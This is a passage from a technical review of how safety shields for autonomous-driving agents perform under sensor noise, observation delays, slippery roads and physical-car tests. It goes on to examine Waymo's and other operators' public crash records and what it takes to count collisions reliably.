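Cui and colleagues tested how sensing errors affect the learned driver Plan-R1 and their own driver, REINS, which predicts the outcome of an action before taking it. They added random errors to every measurement on the simulated motorway. At the 10% level, the typical error is a tenth of the variable's normal spread. For example, if gaps between vehicles typically vary by 20 metres, the measured gap is typically wrong by about 2 metres. In a separate test, they deleted 5% of the frames.

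| Measurements | Collision rate of REINS | Collision rate of Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames lost | 6.88% | 16.50% |

At the highest noise level, REINS's collision rate rose by 44% and Plan-R1's by 55%. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the margin in REINS's rule thresholds and to its checking each action against a prediction several steps long instead of a single reading.

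REINS already had a 5.67% collision rate with perfect measurements, so this test cannot measure how noise affects an agent that has no collisions without it. The test also leaves out the errors that probably matter most, such as a hidden vehicle or a tracker that confuses two cars. Random errors tend to cancel out from one frame to the next, but a vehicle can stay hidden for several seconds.

A proof can allow for measurement errors if they have a known maximum size, because the shield can enlarge every predicted area by that amount. The random errors in this test follow a bell curve, so they have no maximum size. With a margin of three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 falls outside the margin, which at five readings per second is about once every 74 seconds for each measured quantity. Most of these errors would do no harm, but the guarantee would no longer cover every moment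 of the drive.

Corso and colleagues use a harsher test of noise, because their adversary chooses the errors. *ANTI-CARLA* (2022) applies the same idea to heavy rain and covered cameras. It found a range of failures in an unshielded driver that had completed 100% of the standard CARLA benchmark. The driver's perfect score in clear conditions was therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in bad ones, and those conditions could also have misled a shield that relied on the same cameras.

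### Late observations

Even accurate measurements are slightly out of date by the time the shield uses them. Wang and Althoff's shield took an average of 473 milliseconds per check, and a car at 30 m/s covers 14 metres in that time.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield designed for delayed observations. The shield assumes a maximum delay. It works out every state the traffic could be in now from the last known state and the actions the car has taken since, and it permits an action only if that action is safe in all of those states.

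The shield was tested in CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. In one set of tests, the ego vehicle and another car approached a junction without traffic lights. The shield's model used half-second time steps, and each car could speed up, slow down or coast, with acceleration and braking fixed at 2 m/s².

Without a delay, the shield made the car brake continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and switched on and off several times, because it prepared for dangerous behaviour by the other car that often did not happen. The car avoided a collision in every scenario the researchers tried, but they say only that they tried "several" with different positions and speeds, so the result gives no useful upper bound on the collision rate.

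The limit of 2 m/s² makes the problem much easier. With a delay of three steps, or 1.5 seconds, the other car could be up to 2.25 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. With the 8 m/s² limit from the city-driving study, it could be up to 9 metres either way, so the shield would have to keep four times as much road clear to allow for the delay. Human drivers often brake harder than 2 m/s², so the guarantee does not cover some ordinary driving.

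The researchers also tested the shield with pedestrians who could move one metre in any direction per step. The shield occasionally reached a state in which it could find no safe action, because its model rounds positions and speeds. The car never broke the safety rule, but the shield could not guarantee this in those states. A car could also have rolled slowly into someone without breaking the rule, which treated a state as unsafe only if the car was moving faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crossing than the car was.

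Planning for longer delays also takes more computation. For the junction, the software took 13 seconds to build a shield for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. It builds the shield before the drive, so this does not slow the car, but a model with more vehicles would take far longer.

### Slippery roads and harder braking

There is little direct evidence about shielded agents on slippery roads. Corso and colleagues name road friction as something an adversary could control, but their experiments do not vary it.

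The closest evidence concerns the difference between a shield's model and the simulated car. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter with a proof that it keeps a car away from obstacles. In simulation, the car did not always keep the intended distance of 4 metres, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simple vehicle model used in the proof and the simulated car's motion. When they placed the obstacles differently from in training, the car hit almost none of them, which still falls short of the proof's guarantee. The proof did not cover the edge of the road, and as a side effect, agents trained with the filter hit the kerb more often.

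Low grip would make this kind of mismatch much larger. If a shield assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² but snow reduces this to 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 67 metres instead of the assumed 25. A plan to stop safely 30 metres ahead would pass the shield's check, but the car would slide well past that point.

Low grip increases the safe following distance more when the car ahead is slower. If two cars travel at the same speed on the same snow, both lose the same braking power and the safe distance hardly changes. If the car ahead is travelling at only 10 m/s, low grip increases the difference between their braking distances from 19 metres to 50 metres. Tests in which all traffic moves at a similar speed could therefore miss most of the effect of low grip.

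A collision can also happen when another vehicle brakes only slightly harder than the shield assumes. Suppose the gap is 9.6 metres, as in the earlier safe-distance example, and the shield assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it after about 2.6 seconds, at a relative speed of about 5 m/s.

Researchers could measure how sensitive a shield is to violations of its assumptions by repeating the same scenarios while raising the other vehicles' braking from just below the assumed limit to well above it, and reporting the collision rate at each level. A second series could lower the ego vehicle's tire grip in the same way. Two shields with no collisions inside their limits could give very different results, because one might still prevent collisions when a limit is slightly exceeded, while the other might fail as soon as a driver brakes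 slightly harder than assumed.

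## Tests with physical cars and records from public roads

On a physical car, delay, inexact steering and noisy measurements affect every run, even if the researchers didn't plan for them. Of the three studies in the table, only one put a shielded agent in control of a physical vehicle, a model car half a metre long. The other two involved people or vehicle controls, but the driving took place in the CARLA simulator.

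| Test | Vehicle | Runs | What moved the other road users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochdumper and colleagues | F1TENTH model car, up to 0.5 m/s | One path shown with the shield, one without | Nothing (one fixed obstacle) | Crash without the shield, none with it |
| Yan and colleagues | Simulated car | At least 100 per test condition | Scripted traffic | No collisions in ordinary traffic, up to 13.4% with forced cut-ins |
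| *GuardAD*, closed loop | Simulated car | Not stated | CARLA | Route success rose from 8.46% to 12.32% |
| *GuardAD*, laboratory | Simulator controls, with a human driver | 20 per condition | A simulated pedestrian | Collisions in 35% (human), 65% (model alone) and 40% (model with *GuardAD*) |

### One obstacle and a model car

The F1TENTH car carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Kochdumper and colleagues trained its driving agent without a shield on four maps that were similar but not identical to the real course. On the real course, the unshielded agent steered the car into an obstacle. With the shield on, the car went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

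The preparation is more informative than the run. The researchers recorded the real car and used conformance testing to measure how far its motion and sensor readings departed from their model. The measured position could be wrong by up to about 6 centimetres, and the shield allowed for every error within the measured limits. The highway studies in the section on proofs recommended conformance testing but did not report running it.

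Computing time also matters more on a real car, which keeps moving while the shield calculates. The main calculation took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer, during which the car moved at most 7 centimetres. A car at 30 m/s would cover 4.2 metres in that time. To allow for this movement, the paper describes a method that reserves a fixed time for the calculation, predicts every position the car could reach by the end of it, and plans from there. If the calculation overruns, the car keeps to its previous safe plan. The paper does not say whether the model car used this method.

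The driver also has less direct control of the model car. In the same researchers' 2,000 recorded traffic scenarios, the driver set the car's acceleration. The model car accepts only a desired speed, and a separate controller adjusts the motor to reach it. The shield's model of the car therefore has to include that controller and its errors.

The simulated tests mostly gave the shield exact positions, but this car had to work out its own position from LiDAR data and draw shapes around the LiDAR points. This tested sensing under easy conditions, because a fixed obstacle stays where the sensor last detected it. In moving traffic, the car would also have to estimate speeds and predict where each vehicle could go.

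The result shows that the shield can run on real hardware and prevent a crash there, but it provides almost no evidence about the collision rate. A car that crashed in 40% of runs would still have a 60% chance of completing a single run safely, and repeating the run would provide evidence only about that course. The low speed also makes crashes easier to avoid, since at 0.5 m/s even gentle braking of 1 m/s² stops the car within 13 centimetres.

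### People in driving simulators

Yan and colleagues had ten people drive the ego vehicle in a motion simulator, a moving platform with a virtual-reality display, and compared the drivers' average performance with the agent's. The participants did not drive the surrounding vehicles, so the agent never had to deal with a human driver.

The comparison covered traffic from 8 to 44 vehicles, although the agent had trained with 24. The human drivers' safety varied with traffic density, while the researchers describe the agent's safety as "near-ceiling". But their tables of results with forced cut-ins include no human drivers, so the tables cannot show how many of the agent's collisions a person would have avoided.

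The same equipment could support a harder test in which a person drives a neighbouring car and tries to merge in front of the agent. This would add human reaction times and impatience without putting anyone at risk.

*GuardAD* describes its laboratory experiment as a "physical-world vehicle" study, but the driving took place in the CARLA simulator. An experienced driver operated the controls while a simulated pedestrian ran into the lane. The researchers recorded what the driver saw, then gave the recordings to DriveLM, a language model for driving, with and without the safety check, so neither version controlled the car. They counted a trial as a collision if there was no stop command within the 2.5 seconds before the recorded collision time.

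This rule can count a stop that would have come too late. On another benchmark, DriveLM with *GuardAD* took an average of 1.77 seconds to reach a decision on a large server. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and the model starts to decide 2.5 seconds before the collision. By the time it decides, the car is 10 metres from the pedestrian, but it needs 12 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s².

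The experiment also had too few trials to establish that the checked model comes close to the human driver's 35% collision rate. The model's eight collisions in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The human result still shows that the scenario was hard, since an experienced driver hit the pedestrian in 7 of 20 trials.

The closed-loop test is better evidence because the model's decisions moved the car. The reported 45.60% improvement in route success is correct as a relative figure, but the absolute gain was less than 4 percentage points, and nearly 88% of routes still failed. Route success also doesn't measure the collision rate, because a car can fail a route without hitting anything.

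*GuardAD* also offers less protection than a shield that replaces unsafe actions. When it finds a broken rule, it adds a warning to the model's instructions and asks again, so the final action still comes from the model. The researchers also tried forcing a cautious action such as stopping. On a benchmark of accident scenes, that lowered the accident rate from 35.61% to 28.74%, but the score for driving decisions fell from 52.21 to 38.16. (Another language model judged both.)

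### How many collisions a fleet has had

Driverless taxis have covered the distance that these experiments lack. Their crash records show how a complete system of sensors, software and fleet operations performed, so they do not test the shields discussed here or show what any one safety component prevented. The records are still a useful comparison because they show what counting collisions involves when the other road users are real.

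US operators must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines these reports from all operators, which cover 828 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, some with a safety driver on board. About 295 were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, and 103 involved an airbag deployment or an injury above the lowest category. The total therefore depends heavily on the severity threshold. The figure of 295 is probably too low, because a language model sorted the crashes using the operators' written accounts, which often leave out police involvement.

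Tows are a misleading measure of severity because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. In the full set of reports up to 2026, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 after which the other party's vehicle was towed.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) travelled without a human driver up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of fault.

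| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These rates correspond to about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Many of the crashes Waymo reported were much milder. In 41% of the reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

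A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An outside analysis by Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by Jang, supports this, finding 68% fewer crashes that people should report to the police.

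Insurance claims are another way to count collisions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims are closer to a count of at-fault collisions because they concern damage the operator may have to pay for.

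### Choices behind the human comparison

Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction against that rate would still be about 74%, compared with 82% after the adjustment.

Empty taxis also lower the injury count. Jang found that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, somebody was hurt in 43.8% of those with an occupied car and 13.8% of those with an empty one. Some of the low injury rate therefore comes from having fewer people to injure, not from better driving.

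Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data would not list an untouched vehicle. This keeps Waymo's data consistent with the police data, but it also excludes a crash in which a taxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other. The standard highway-env task has a similar gap.

The human benchmark also excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison therefore cannot be used to predict how a shielded agent would perform on a freeway.

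### Why a fleet with few crashes still has some

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

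A driverless car can avoid hitting other vehicles but has much less control over being hit. Among the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval: roughly once for every 20 times to once for every four). For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one.

This does not prove that the driverless cars were blameless. Jang warns that if abrupt braking makes a car more likely to be hit, the ratio makes the car look safer than it is. The data show no sign of this, since driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. But this evidence is weak because a car's speed at impact does not show how suddenly it slowed down. For shielded agents, which often brake hard, researchers would need the braking record before each collision.

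Who describes a crash also affects which vehicle is judged to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. A language model reading the operators' descriptions gave the same result in only 7 of them, even though it was instructed to consider only the contact points. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to calculate the ratio. Researchers who count only at-fault collisions could likewise decide fault from measured positions and speeds.

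A claim of zero collisions of any kind is not believable over a long enough distance on shared roads, however well the car drives. A claim of zero at-fault collisions is possible, but it needs a rule for assigning fault and a count of the collisions that the rule excludes.

Short tests cannot show the difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human rate, which is more than five times as high. A test of 2,000 one-kilometre runs would almost certainly record no injury crash at either rate.

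### Three zeros from public roads

Waymo's record lists no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's mileage and human crash rates, assuming that crashes occur independently.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
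| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | About 15% |

The Los Angeles zero is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. The zero over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta is only weak evidence, because average human drivers would have had no such crash over that distance about one time in seven. Waymo has had about three serious crashes across all its cities, so none of the three zeros means that such a crash cannot happen.

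The zeros could also change without another crash, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by the time it publishes.
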